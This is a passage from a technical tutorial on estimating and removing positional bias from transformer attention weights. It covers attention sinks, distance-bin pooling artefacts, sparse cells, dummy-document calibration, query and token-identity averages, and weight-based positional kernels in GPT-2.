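Suppose 12 pairs of tokens are the same large distance apart. The pair that includes the first token has an attention weight of 0.70, and the other 11 have weights of 0.0005. The average is then 0.0588, so the first-token pair has a residual of +0.641 and each of the others has a residual of −0.058. An analyst might wrongly conclude from the negative residuals that the head avoids distant tokens. If the pool contains short texts, the same problem occurs at moderate distances. In a 110-token text, only ten pairs are 100 tokens apart, and one of them includes the first token.

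Dangal and Shakya measured how attention declines with distance in three models and found unusually high weights at distance 100. GPT-2's average weight was 0.0017 at distance 95 but 0.0156 at distance 100, only 15% below its value at distance 5. In LLaMA-3.2-1B and OPT-1.3B, the weights at distance 100 were 3.7 and 2.6 times the weights at distance 5. They attribute the jump to the attention sink, because in their sampling scheme the key 100 tokens back was sometimes the first token, and they excluded that distance from their analysis.

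The size of the jump implies that the first token was sampled as a key far more often than it would be in full-length texts. If it receives about half of GPT-2's attention, it must have been the key in roughly one of every 36 sampled pairs, compared with one in 412 for a 512-token text. Possibly, every sampled query had at least 100 tokens before it, and many passages were barely longer than that. Keys 95 tokens back would then never be the first token, while keys 100 tokens back often would. The sampling of queries can therefore create a spike at one distance, even though the sink itself doesn't depend on that distance.

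The correction a model needs depends on the strength of its attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) measured an average weight of 0.563 on the first token in the middle and later layers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites an earlier study in which a 15-billion-parameter model gave the first token 46.7% of its attention on average, and 83% in one layer. Adding a gate, which lets a head output almost nothing when no token is relevant, reduced the average to 4.8%.

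Context length also affects the measurement of sinks, because early queries have few tokens to attend to besides the first. Ran-Milo and colleagues used only queries in the second half of each text for this reason. Rizwan and colleagues left out only the first query. They compared the average weight on the first token with 1/T, where T is the number of tokens, and concluded that an average of 0.5 in a 160-token text would be about eighty times an even share. The correct ratio is about 17, because a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token 1/2 at the second query, 1/3 at the third, and so on, for an average of 0.029.

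The usual fix is to exclude pairs whose key is the first token. In GPT-2, this should work whatever the first token is. Ran-Milo and colleagues removed the first token's own vector, and the attention sink hardly changed, with an average weight of 0.561. When they instead replaced the first position vector with the second, the average weight fell to 0.017.

Excluding the first token may not be enough in other models. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that the first token receives the most attention in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models, but it also describes sinks on other tokens that carry little meaning. In experiments described in *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026), a fixed token placed near the start drew attention away from the first position. When that token was more than about 16 positions from the start, the first token was the sink again.

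Finding the sinks first therefore helps in deciding what to exclude. The survey mentions a rule that identifies a token as a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds a threshold, for example 1,000 times the average. If the total is a column sum of one head's attention matrix, no token in a short text could reach that threshold, because the average column sum is exactly 1 and no column sum in a 512-token text can exceed 512. Plotting the mean weight that each position and each common token receives in every head avoids having to choose a threshold.

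A researcher who wants to keep the sink in the analysis can give it a separate average. Adler and colleagues do this by keeping a separate column for the token that marks the start of the text. Here, the researcher would average the weights on key 1 for each query position or query band, and compute M(p) from all the other keys.

### Wide distance bins

Pooling many distances in one bin can reverse the sign of a result, as it did in Xiang's early analysis of WikiText-2. To see how, let b(p) be the mean log weight of the comparison pairs at distance p, after any adjustment for distance, and let U(p) be the difference between the labelled pairs and the comparison pairs at that distance. Within the bin, a share v₁(p) of the labelled pairs and a share v₀(p) of the comparison pairs lie at distance p. The difference between the two group means is

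Σ v₁(p) U(p) + Σ [v₁(p) − v₀(p)] b(p)

The first sum is the effect the researcher wants to measure. The second is an artefact that arises when the two groups have different mixtures of distances and the baseline still varies with distance.

Suppose a bin contains only distances 100 and 200. The baseline is −0.5 at distance 100 and +0.5 at distance 200, and labelled pairs are 0.2 lower than comparison pairs at both. If 80% of the labelled pairs but only 40% of the comparison pairs are at distance 200, the labelled mean is +0.10 and the comparison mean is −0.10. The pooled difference is +0.20, although the true difference is −0.20 at each distance.

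Xiang's two groups were less imbalanced, with mean distances 17.5 tokens apart. This imbalance could turn a negative difference into a positive one only if the baseline was higher, on balance, at the distances where pairs in neighbouring paragraphs were more common.

Subtracting a straight line can leave a baseline that rises with distance, even though attention falls with distance. Attention falls steeply at first and then levels off, even on a logarithmic scale, so the line is too steep for the flat part. For example, fitting a line to the logarithms of Dangal and Shakya's average GPT-2 weights at distances of 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95 leaves remainders of +0.63, −0.42, −0.55, −0.06 and +0.40. Beyond distance 50, a group of pairs slightly further apart than its comparison group would therefore appear to receive more attention.

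Equal mean distances don't rule out the artefact. With a curved baseline, a group of pairs all at distance 50 would differ from a group split evenly between 5 and 95, even though both average 50. In Xiang's early analysis, the Python results avoided most of the bias because the two groups had similar distributions of distance, not just similar means.

The same kind of reversal occurs outside attention research. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* lists as a misperception the belief that a continuous variable is still well controlled after it is split into categories. In *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found a reversal caused by mixing token types. They disturbed either the early or the late layers of a language model and compared the loss of accuracy on solutions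 to maths problems and Wikipedia text. In Qwen2.5-7B, the pooled comparison gave +0.025, which would suggest that early layers matter more for maths. Whitespace made up 8.1% of the tokens to predict in the maths texts and 2.5% in Wikipedia, and excluding whitespace changed the result to −0.025.

Li and colleagues found a positive pooled result in all five models they checked. Replication across models does little to rule out an error caused by pooling, because the same texts produce the same mixture in each model. This also applies to distance bins, so agreement between several training runs is no reason to trust a pooled estimate.

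Comparing pairs only at exactly the same distance removes the artefact, since the second sum disappears. The researcher still has to decide how to weight the distances when combining them. Xiang weighted them by the number of pairs, by the precision of each estimate, and equally, and the final estimates agreed to within about 0.03. If effects really differ between distances, the choice of weights matters more, and plotting the difference at each distance is better than reporting only one number.

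When there are too few token pairs to match distances exactly, bins should be narrow where attention changes quickly with distance. GPT-2's average weight halves between distances 5 and 10 but falls by only 3% between 65 and 80. A bin covering 65 to 80 would therefore leave much less positional bias than one covering 5 to 10, although it is three times as wide.

### Too few pairs in a cell

Exact matching creates many small groups, or cells, each containing the pairs with one combination of token distance and paragraph distance. In Python code, Xiang found spurious increases in attention with a minimum of 200 pairs per cell, which disappeared when the minimum was 2,000. In a plot of token distance against paragraph distance, these increases formed a diagonal band along the edge of the data, where cells had just enough pairs to pass the minimum.

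Ordinary sampling noise is unlikely to explain these cells. If the log weights in a cell had a standard deviation of 1, 200 independent pairs would give a standard error of 0.07. The overall estimate for Python was −0.772, so a cell's estimate would have to be off by about 11 standard errors to change sign. A better explanation is that the pairs were not independent.

A single paragraph boundary can supply up to p pairs at distance p. At distance 200, for example, each of the first 200 tokens after the boundary is paired with the token 200 positions before it. All the pairs in a 200-pair cell could therefore come from one boundary in one file, and 2,000 pairs could come from as few as ten boundaries. Requiring a minimum number of separate texts in each cell would guard against this more directly than requiring a minimum number of pairs.

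Both groups in a comparison need enough data. With 10,000 labelled pairs and 50 comparison pairs at some distance, the difference between their means is only about as precise as it would be with 100 pairs in each group. Weighting the distances by the number of labelled pairs would give this imprecise estimate a lot of influence.

When the minimum is raised, the remaining cells may represent different distances. The paragraph distance at which Xiang's fitted curve for WikiText-2 was lowest fell from 4.11 to 2.92, 2.70, 2.67 and then 2.51 as the minimum rose in steps from 200 to 3,000. Above a minimum of about 3,400, too few paragraph distances were left to fit the curve. Xiang therefore reports the curve's lowest value but makes no claim about where it occurs in WikiText-2. Other results were more stable. For OpenWebText, the lowest value was −0.231 with a minimum of 200 but stayed between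 −0.295 and −0.310 with minimums from 1,000 to 3,000.

A researcher can test whether an effect is real by repeating the analysis with several minimum counts per cell. A spurious effect in sparse cells should disappear as the minimum rises, while a real one should persist as long as the remaining cells cover similar distances.

### Labels that distance almost determines

Collecting more text fills sparse cells, but some cells stay empty no matter how much is collected. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* makes this distinction for medical and social research, separating combinations that are missing from the data by chance from those that are impossible by nature. Matching can't help with impossible combinations because there is nothing to match with.

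Xiang trained one model whose labels had this problem. Its paragraph number increased at regular intervals, such as every 132 tokens for WikiText-2, rather than at real paragraph breaks. Two tokens 66 positions apart then have a 50% chance of being in the same block, while tokens 200 positions apart are always one or two blocks apart. Pairs in the same block and pairs two blocks apart never occur at the same distance, so they can't be compared at equal distance.

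Two tokens less than 132 apart can be in the same block or in neighbouring blocks, but comparing these two groups of pairs is misleading. At distance 66, a pair crosses into the previous block only if its query is among the first 66 tokens of its own block, so comparing crossing pairs with other pairs also compares the first half of each block with the second half. Xiang excluded this model from every comparison of attention across paragraph distances.

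Natural text has a milder form of the same problem. The longest paragraph in WikiText-2 has 465 tokens, so no two tokens further apart than that can share a paragraph. Beyond 1,024 tokens, paragraph distance and token distance rise together so closely that Xiang did not try to separate them. Linguistic labels can be even more closely tied to token distance. Two pieces of the same word are almost always one or two tokens apart, and an English article usually comes just before its noun or is separated from it by an adjective.

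When all pairs at a given distance have the label, subtracting the average of those pairs always leaves them with a mean residual of zero. Taking the average from a separate comparison group of unlabeled pairs doesn't help, because there are none at that distance and so no baseline to subtract. A regression that includes both distance and the label is the most misleading option, because it still produces an estimate, but one that depends on the assumed shape of the distance curve.

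GPT-2's averages show how large the error can be. Suppose a label applies to every pair at distance 5 and to none at distances 20, 50, 80 and 95. A regression with a linear term for distance would fit its line to the four longer distances and attribute the gap between that line and the average at distance 5 to the label. The label would appear to raise the log weight by 1.39, a fourfold increase in attention, only because the log weight does not decline linearly with distance.

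The fix is to find or create texts in which token pairs at the same distance have different labels. Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars do this by varying where phrases end. Xiang could also change the paragraph numbers while leaving the tokens in place. This directly removes the link between distance and label, but it is only possible in a model that receives paragraph numbers. Otherwise, the researcher has to limit the conclusion to distances where both kinds of pair occur.

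Counting the labelled and comparison pairs at each distance and in each query band reveals this problem without running a model. Li and colleagues used a similar check for their mixtures of token types, predicting from tokenized text alone which pairs of text collections were likely to give a misleading comparison. All the predictions they scored on new pairs were correct.

### A diagnostic table

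| Problem | Symptom | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Context length | At a fixed distance, residuals fall as the query moves later in the text | Separate averages for narrow query bands |
| Attention sink | A jump in M(p), or negative residuals for almost all pairs at long distances | Exclude sink tokens, or give them their own average |
| Wide distance bins | The result changes size or sign as the bins get narrower | Compare pairs at exactly the same distance |
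| Too few pairs | Isolated reversals at the edge of the data that vanish with a higher minimum | Require enough pairs and enough separate texts in each cell |
| Labels tied to distance | Few distances contain both labelled and comparison pairs | Use texts where the label varies at a fixed distance, or narrow the claim |

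## Other ways to estimate the positional part

The distance average holds distance fixed and averages over everything else, including the tokens, texts and query positions. It therefore includes the effects of content typical of each distance, but misses attention sinks and the effect of context length. Other baselines hold something else fixed, such as the position in the prompt, the key itself or the identity of the two tokens. Each removes a different part of the attention weight, so the residuals are useful for different questions.

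### Reference inputs

The most direct way to measure how much attention a position attracts is to put the same uninformative text in every position and record the weights. In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) did this for documents in a prompt, to learn why language models answer questions less accurately when the relevant document is in the middle of a long prompt. In their main test, they gave the chat model Vicuna-7B a question and 20 retrieved documents, only one of which contained the answer. For each document, they averaged the weights from the last token of the prompt to the document's tokens, over all layers and heads. Documents near the beginning and the end received the most attention, even after the documents were shuffled.

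Let a(doc, k) be this average for a document in slot k. Hsieh and colleagues assume that it is a sum of relevance, positional bias and noise:

a(doc, k) = relevance(doc) + bias(k) + noise

They then move one fixed dummy document through all the slots and subtract its attention from that of the real document in the same slot:

a(doc, k) − a(dummy, k) ≈ relevance(doc) − relevance(dummy)

The dummy's relevance is the same in every slot, so it shifts all the calibrated values equally and does not affect the ranking. Suppose the dummy gets a weight of 0.0010 in slot 1 and 0.0002 in slot 10. If an irrelevant document in slot 1 has a weight of 0.0010 and a relevant document in slot 10 has 0.0005, the raw weights rank the irrelevant document higher. Subtracting the dummy's weights gives calibrated values of zero and +0.0003, which rank the relevant document higher.

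The assumption held moderately well. When one document received more attention in slot k than in slot l, a second document did too in 83% of cases. When one document received more attention than another in slot k, it also received more in slot l in 72% of cases. Chance would give 50% for both. Hsieh and colleagues also compared the difference in attention between two documents in one slot with the difference between the same two in another slot, and found a rank correlation of 0.76. A model that adds logarithms instead of weights gave 0.75, so this test doesn't show whether position adds to the effect of relevance or multiplies it.

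One test of whether the calibrated values identify relevant documents was to rank the documents in each prompt and count how often the top three included the one with the answer. That document was always in the middle of the prompt. The table also includes two methods that don't use attention weights.

| Ranking method | 10 documents | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated attention | 36.4% | 20.5% |
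| Asking the model whether each document is relevant | 55.2% | 40.1% |
| How likely the model finds the question, given the document | 68.5% | 58.2% |
| Calibrated attention | 74.3% | 68.3% |

A random order would score 30% and 15%, so the uncalibrated weights were only slightly better than chance. But a test with the answer always in the middle can't detect overcorrection. A baseline that was too high at both ends would push middle documents up the ranking regardless of their content and still score well.

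A second experiment by Hsieh and colleagues is more reassuring on this point. They changed the model's attention while it was answering so that each document's share depended on its calibrated value, and they also tested prompts with the answer in other positions. Accuracy improved in 22 of 24 comparisons, and by 6 to 15 percentage points when the answer was in the middle.

Dummy calibration removes everything that depends only on the slot, including distance and any sink that position causes. All the weights come from the last token of the prompt, so context length hardly varies. Because the dummy has the same content in every slot, the baseline, unlike M(p), does not absorb content that is typical of a distance. Calibration does not remove interactions between relevance and position, or the effect of competition, where a very relevant document lowers the weights of all the others.

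The drawback is that the method needs one extra run of the model for each slot, or 20 for a prompt with 20 documents. Doing the same for every token in a 512-token text would take 512 runs, while a distance average needs one run per text and can then be reused for every text of the same kind.

A related method for search engines needs no reference input, so it avoids the extra runs. Dense retrieval models compress a passage into a single vector, read from one token called the pooling token. That token tends to attend mostly to the beginning of the passage, so searches often miss information that comes later. An earlier method by Schuhmacher and others divided the passage into segments and rescaled the pooling token's attention weights so that every segment received the same total.

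Michail, Schuhmacher and colleagues (2027), in *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval*, made two changes to it. They left the pooling token's weight on itself alone, and they made the strength of the correction adjustable. With the pooling token at position j and n segments, the fully equalised weight on another token i is

A′(j,i) = [1 − A(j,j)] / n × A(j,i) / (total weight on the segment that contains i)

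and the model uses λA′ + (1 − λ)A, where λ runs from 0 (no correction) to 1.

Halfway correction worked better than full equalisation. For the retrieval model bge-m3-dense, applying the earlier method at full strength in half of the layers raised the score for questions about the last third of a passage from 71.9 to 76.7, but lowered it for the first third from 88.8 to 75.4. Michail and colleagues chose λ = 0.5 with segments of 128 tokens and tested these settings on a benchmark covering 10 languages and 31 subject areas. The gap between the best and worst positions, as a fraction of the best score, shrank by up to 43%. Overall retrieval quality stayed about the same or improved by up to 4.8%.

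Part of the harm from full equalisation came from overwriting the pooling token's weight on itself. In some layers of another model, this weight was above 0.83. With six segments in total, the earlier method would cut a weight of 0.85 to 1/6, which multiplies all the other weights by 5.6.

The new implementation of the correction needs less than 0.1 MiB of extra memory for a batch of 2,048-token passages and adds 4% to 10% to the encoding time, compared with a run that already writes out the attention weights. The old one needed 5 to 7 GiB, and encoding took two to three times as long. Searches are no slower, because the correction happens during indexing.

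Equalisation overestimates the positional part, though. It treats every difference between segments as bias, even when one segment contains the main point of the passage. After full equalisation, all segments have the same total, so only tokens in the same segment can be compared.

### Averages over queries

A researcher can also measure how much attention a key receives from all queries, rather than how much a position receives from one query. *Disentangling Semantic Attention from Structural Bias in the Attention Manifold* (Jiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to models that answer questions about images. These models turn an image into tokens and place them before the text. Some image tokens receive a lot of attention from every word, whatever the word means, and Jiao and colleagues suspected that this makes models describe objects that aren't there.

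Their baseline for an image token i is its average weight over all text queries:

Q(i) = mean of A(j,i) over all text tokens j

They subtract a multiple of this average and set negative results to zero:

A′(j,i) = max{0, A(j,i) − λ[1 + βV(i)]Q(i)}

V(i) lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for tokens whose hidden states have high variance, which is typical of sinks. With the default setting of λ = β = 1, the method subtracts between one and two times the average, so a weight remains only if it is well above what the image token usually receives. Finally, the method returns some of the removed attention to the remaining keys, and returns more when their weights are concentrated on a few of them.

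Jiao and colleagues applied this to the first two layers of LLaVA-v1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 85.2%. Precision increased from 71.8% to 85.8% while recall fell from 90.4% to 85.7%, so the model also answered yes less often. The share of image captions that mentioned a nonexistent object fell from 55% to 49%.

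They also tested the model's accuracy after a user contradicts a correct answer with a false statement. It was 24.7% for the unmodified model, 33.9% with a system prompt warning that users may be misleading, and 41.7% with both that prompt and the subtraction. The time per question hardly changed, from 0.41 to 0.42 seconds.

Most of the improvement depended on the whole procedure, so this result does not show that the query average alone isolates the bias. When Jiao and colleagues left out the variance factor V(i), accuracy after the false statement was 35.2%. Without the last step it was 33.9%, the same as with the warning alone. The choice of text queries also mattered, since averaging over the image tokens instead gave only 34.3%.

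Subtracting each key's average over queries removes a head's preference for particular keys but leaves its preference for particular distances. Suppose a head gives 0.9 to the previous token in a 100-token text. Key 50 has 51 possible queries, counting itself, and only query 51 gives it 0.9. Its query average is therefore about 0.018, and subtracting this leaves a residual of 0.88 for that pair. Subtracting the distance average would leave almost nothing. If every query instead gives 0.5 to the first token, as with an attention sink, subtracting the query average removes the sink completely, while the distance average spreads the sink's weight over all the pairs at each distance.

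Subtracting the query average also removes attention that a key should receive. If an image shows a single red skirt, the words "red", "silk" and "skirt" should all attend to the same region, and subtracting their average would erase this shared attention. Jiao and colleagues mention this risk, which is one reason for the variance factor.

The causal mask also complicates averaging in ordinary text, where a token's only queries are itself and later tokens. An early token's average therefore includes many long distances, and the last token's average is a single weight, so its residual is always zero. Image tokens don't have this problem because all the text tokens come after the image, which gives every image token the same set of queries.

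### Averages by token identity

The averages that Adler and colleagues used keep the identity of both tokens fixed. Let W(x,y) be the average total weight that a query token x gives to all the occurrences of a key token y, in contexts that contain y. For one particular context, the predicted weight is

predicted weight of x on y = W(x,y) / [sum of W(x,z) over all the different tokens z in the context]

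with an adjustment when tokens occur more than once. If "was" has averages of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 for the three tokens available to it, the predictions are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Multiplying each prediction by the average value vector of its token, and adding the results, gives a prediction of the head's output. Adler and colleagues measured the deviation as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the actual and predicted outputs.

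This calculation does not use the order of the tokens. Adler and colleagues confirmed that shuffling the contexts left the predictions unchanged. Any effect of word order on a head's attention, including a preference for nearby tokens, must therefore be in the residual. For a head that always attends to the previous token, the prediction spreads the weight over every token in the context, so the residual is large in each individual text.

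Position also affects the averages. "United" usually comes right before "States", so a head that favours near tokens will have a high W for this pair even if it doesn't recognise the name. Adler and colleagues found evidence of this overlap when they used the averages to predict how the mean hidden state of each common token changes from layer to layer in GPT-2 small. The predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.907 with the true values. When they replaced the attention averages with counts of how often two words occur within five words of each other, the similarity was still 0.834.

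#### Replacing heads during training

To find out when models begin to depend on context-specific attention, Adler and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention heads with their predictions of those outputs at 19 points in training. They used the Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, which are open and have published checkpoints. They made the replacement in every head and layer when the query was one of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, which make up 65% of the text, and left attention unchanged for other queries. They then compared the models' losses on 100,000 tokens of new text.

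For about the first 100 training steps, replacing the heads changed the loss by only a few thousandths of a nat, although the loss had already fallen by more than three nats. This difference began to grow at around step 128 and rose sharply through steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form in these models. The timing was the same in all three model sizes. By the end of training, the larger models had lower losses than the small one, but all three had similar losses with their heads replaced. Much of the larger models' advantage therefore seems to come from processing that depends on the particular context.

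The early result is not very surprising, because the heads were still close to their random starting state. The averages therefore left out little variation between tokens. After adjusting for how often each token occurs, the average attention that a head gave to different tokens varied by a factor of only about 1.5 at the start of training, compared with more than 20 at the end.

The later gap also measures more than learning from context. The replacement also destroys attention to the previous token, so a model that had only learned to use the last two words instead of one would lose accuracy too. This might explain why the gap opened well before the induction heads appeared.

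#### Finding heads that learn from the prompt

Adler and colleagues also used the deviation to look for heads involved in in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt without changing its weights. In one test, they gave GPT-2 a 128-token passage twice in a row. The deviation rose at the start of the second copy, where the model could predict tokens from the first copy. It rose most in head 1 of layer 5, a known induction head.

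GPT-2's average deviation was 0.46 for random tokens with a repeated stretch, 0.37 for prompts with five worked examples of a task, and 0.29 for both ordinary web text and random tokens without repetition. The random tokens without repetition contain nothing to learn, and most of their deviation came from unusual attention weights, because random text contains combinations of tokens that rarely occur in the corpus. A high deviation can therefore result from unusual text rather than from sophisticated processing in the head.

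As the smallest Pythia model trained, the heads with high deviations came to be the induction heads. The rank correlation between deviation and induction across the 144 heads was not significantly different from zero up to step 256. It then reached 0.37 at step 512 and peaked at 0.71 when induction heads formed.

Adler and colleagues ranked all 144 heads in GPT-2 by deviation, this time averaging each head's output over all the contexts of a query token before comparing it with the prediction. The top 20 included three induction heads and five heads that earlier work had identified as copying names from earlier in a sentence. But five of the top seven were positional heads, which pass on the absolute position of the token they attend to.

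Four heads that always attend to the previous token were near the bottom of the same ranking, although they too are positional. They score low because the errors in individual texts cancel out when averaged. Over many texts, the tokens immediately before "was" occur in predictable proportions, which the W averages already contain. Anyone who uses this ranking to exclude positional heads would discard the wrong ones, because purely positional heads can score either low or high.

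Inserting the deviations into a model can also change what it does. Adler and colleagues subtracted the corpus prediction from each head's average output on prompts with examples of a task, such as giving antonyms. They added up the differences for the ten heads with the largest ones, and inserted the sum into the model while it processed a prompt without examples. They compared this with an established method that finds heads by patching their outputs, one head at a time, into the model's runs on corrupted prompts.

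On Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the deviations did better on four of six tasks. Accuracy was 93% against 47% for past tenses and 76% against 57% for antonyms, but 1% against 91% for capital cities. The failure came from the choice of heads, because the deviations also reached 91% when Adler and colleagues took them from the ten heads that the patching method had chosen. The two sets of heads had only two or three in common. The deviation method takes only one run per prompt, so it is a quick way to find candidate heads, but its choices need checking.

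### Reading the positional part from the weights

The baselines so far come from running a model on text. In the first layer of GPT-2, the positional part can be computed from the learned weights, because the input to that layer is simply the sum of a token vector x(i) and a position vector u(i). Layer normalisation then divides this sum by its standard deviation, σ(i). It also subtracts the mean and applies a fixed scaling, but these steps are linear and can be merged into the key matrix, K. The key is then

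k(i) = K[x(i) + u(i)] / σ(i)

up to a constant that shifts all the scores of a query equally and so has no effect on the weights. If σ(i) had the same value σ for every key, the attention score would be the sum of two terms:

s(j,i) = q(j)·Kx(i) / (σ√d) + q(j)·Ku(i) / (σ√d) = c(j,i) + g(j,i)

The first term depends on the key's content and the second on its position. The exponential of a sum is a product, so exp s = exp c × exp g. Now define the positional kernel as the softmax of the position terms alone:

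π(j,i) = exp g(j,i) / [exp g(j,1) + … + exp g(j,j)]

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the sum of the exp g terms gives

A(j,i) = π(j,i) exp c(j,i) / [sum of π(j,k) exp c(j,k) over all keys k]

The kernel is the set of weights the head would produce if all the keys had the same content. Suppose three keys have kernel values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the content factor exp c is 3 for the second key and 1 for the others. The weights are then 0.125, 0.5625 and 0.3125. Dividing them by the kernel gives 0.625, 1.875 and 0.625, so the second key's result is exactly 3 times the others, which matches its content factor. Subtracting the kernel gives −0.075, +0.2625 and −0.1875, so the first and third keys appear to differ even though their content factors are equal.

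#### What to do about layer normalisation

In reality, σ(i) depends on both the token and its position. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* handles this with an approximation that separates the two:

k(i) ≈ K[x(i) + u(j)] / σ₁ + K[u(i) − u(j)] / σ₂

Here σ₁ is the value σ would have if the key's token were at the query's position j, and σ₂ is the value of σ at position i for a token vector of typical length. This makes the first term independent of the key's position and the second independent of its token. The approximation is most accurate for keys near the query, where most first-layer heads concentrate their attention. In the six heads the paper examined, it typically moved about 5% of the attention to the wrong keys.

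Some of the 12 first-layer heads had kernels concentrated on nearby tokens, some had kernels that declined slowly with distance, and the rest had nearly uniform kernels. The six heads in question all had slowly declining kernels, and their softmax denominators varied little from text to text. Their combined output could therefore be treated as a weighted sum over the preceding tokens, using denominators from one sample text.

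With this sum, the paper identified more than 100 neurons in the first layer that respond to the general character of a text. One distinguishes Commonwealth from American spelling, although it was not active on the sample text. Across these neurons, the approximate and true inputs had a median correlation of 0.95 on 1,000 web texts. The approximation was worse for texts such as the Bible, which have an unusual proportion of common function words.

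Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, kept layer normalisation exactly as it is and accepted a more complicated formula. GPT-2 also adds a constant vector to every query, which contributes two further terms. Let T be the query and key matrices multiplied together, and b the constant part of the query multiplied by the key matrix. The score then has six terms:

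√d · s(j,i) = [x(j)Tx(i) + u(j)Tu(i) + u(j)Tx(i) + x(j)Tu(i)] / [σ(j)σ(i)] + [b·x(i) + b·u(i)] / σ(i)

Two of these terms contain position vectors but no token vectors in the numerator. The term b·u(i) rises almost linearly with the key's position. It favors nearby tokens even though it does not depend on the query's position. If it equals m·i for some slope m, it also equals m·j − m·p. The m·j is the same for all the keys of a query and cancels in the softmax, leaving a penalty of m for each token of distance, as in ALiBi. The other term, u(j)Tu(i), rises and falls in waves and is also high near the query. After the softmax, the sum of the two terms gives most of the attention to nearby tokens, and the waves almost disappear.

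Kamoda and colleagues compared this prediction with the average weights of query 500 on web text. It matched well for head 7 but not for head 1. In head 1, the term for pairs of tokens, x(j)Tx(i), is much larger than the positional terms and gives higher scores to copies of the current token. In head 7, the same term gives higher scores to tokens that complete a word. For the query "iens", the two highest-scoring keys out of 50,257 are "sap" and "Al", which make "sapiens" and "Aliens".

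They removed one term at a time and recalculated the weights to see how much each term matters. The two terms that combine one token's content with the other's position had less effect than the rest. This supports the assumption that content and position add up in the scores, at least in this layer. The term b·x(i), which raises some tokens' scores for every query, had a large effect. In head 7 it tends to be higher for rarer tokens (its rank correlation with token frequency is −0.68).

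Layer normalisation also has a positional effect. The first token's position vector has an exceptionally high variance, so layer normalisation divides by a large σ there. In the heads concerned, the first token's positional score is negative before normalisation, and the division brings it close to zero, which is high for a positional score in those heads. Kamoda and colleagues suggest that this helps make the first token an attention sink. An analysis that treats σ as constant would not capture this effect. The last of GPT-2's 1,024 positions is also abnormal, probably because it received too little training, so it is safer to leave out queries at that position.

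#### What the kernel removes, and where it applies

The kernel has two advantages over the distance average for computing a residual. First, each query position has its own kernel, which accounts for context length. For a uniform head, π(j,i) is exactly 1/j. Second, the kernel contains no statistics about the text. A head that ignores distance but responds to grammar would have a flat kernel, and dividing by it would leave the response to grammar intact. However, keys still compete with each other because the denominator still includes the content terms of all the keys.

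The calculation does not apply directly to deeper layers, because their inputs are not just the sum of one token vector and one position vector. Earlier layers have mixed in information from other tokens, and some of that information is positional, such as how many sentences have come before. One workaround is to average a head's keys at each position over several hundred texts and treat the result as the position vector's contribution. This assumes that the average content is the same at every position, which is doubtful near the start of a text.

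The positional part is easier to estimate in ALiBi and T5, because the softmax of their distance biases gives a kernel in every layer without an approximation for layer normalisation. This kernel covers only the explicit bias, not the positional information in the hidden states. In RoPE models, distance and content interact, so a single kernel per query may not exist. For example, a head could give one token more attention than another at even positions and less at odd ones.

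### Choosing an estimate

The best baseline depends on which explanation a researcher needs to rule out. The table shows what each baseline would do to four kinds of attention, assuming enough data.

| Baseline | Attention to the previous token | Sink at the first position | A word that attracts every query | A match found only in this text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance average | removed | remains, and distorts long distances | remains | remains |
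| Reference input | removed | removed | remains | remains |
| Query average | remains | removed | removed | remains |
| Token-identity average | remains in single texts | removed if a start marker has its own average | removed | remains |
| Positional kernel | removed | removed, unless σ is treated as constant | remains | remains |

The distance average is usually the most practical choice for comparing many labelled pairs in a deep layer, with separate averages for each query band and the first token excluded. It works with any positional encoding, and the same averages can be used for every label. Its main weakness is with relations that hold mostly at one distance, such as the link between a noun and its article. For those relations, a reference input is worth the extra work, or a kernel can be used if the head is in the first layer of a GPT-2-style model.

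Reference inputs work well for questions about a few large pieces of text and a single query, such as which of ten documents a model uses for its answer. The reference text has to be chosen carefully for deeper layers. Text made of one repeated token would give roughly the positional kernel in the first layer, but in later layers, heads that detect repetition would respond to every key.

Query averages are useful when the keys and queries belong to separate blocks, as with images and questions, and when the suspected problem is a few keys that attract attention from every query, but they are a poor substitute for a distance average in running text.

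Token-identity averages can test whether a head's weights differ from what the tokens alone would predict, but a second baseline is needed to tell whether an unusual weight depends on content or position. Suppose Allen-Zhu and Li's phrase endings had been mostly one token. Comparing the weights with both the token-identity and distance averages would show whether the heads merely gave more weight to that token or to nearby tokens. A joint model of the log weights, with one term for distance and one for each pair of token types, could test both at once where there are enough pairs.

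## Checking that a residual pattern is real and matters to the model

A group of token pairs can have a positive mean residual by chance or because of a positional effect that the subtraction missed. Statistical checks and control models can test for both. Even a real pattern may not affect the model's predictions. Testing whether it does requires changing the attention and measuring how the predictions change.

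### Shuffling the labels

A label shuffle shows how large the mean residual would be if the labels had nothing to do with attention. The researcher keeps the weights fixed, randomly shuffles the labels among pairs with the same distance and query band, and recomputes the mean residual of the labelled pairs. Because labels stay within these groups, the labelled pairs in every shuffle have the same mix of distances and context lengths as those in the real data.

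Here is an example with two groups of four pairs, two of them labelled in each group.

| Group | Average weight | Residuals of labelled pairs | Residuals of other pairs | Possible sums for two labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance 2, early queries | 0.240 | +0.060, +0.020 | −0.020, −0.060 | 0.08, 0.04, 0, 0, −0.04, −0.08 |
| Distance 10, late queries | 0.045 | +0.025, −0.005 | +0.005, −0.025 | 0.03, 0.02, 0, 0, −0.02, −0.03 |

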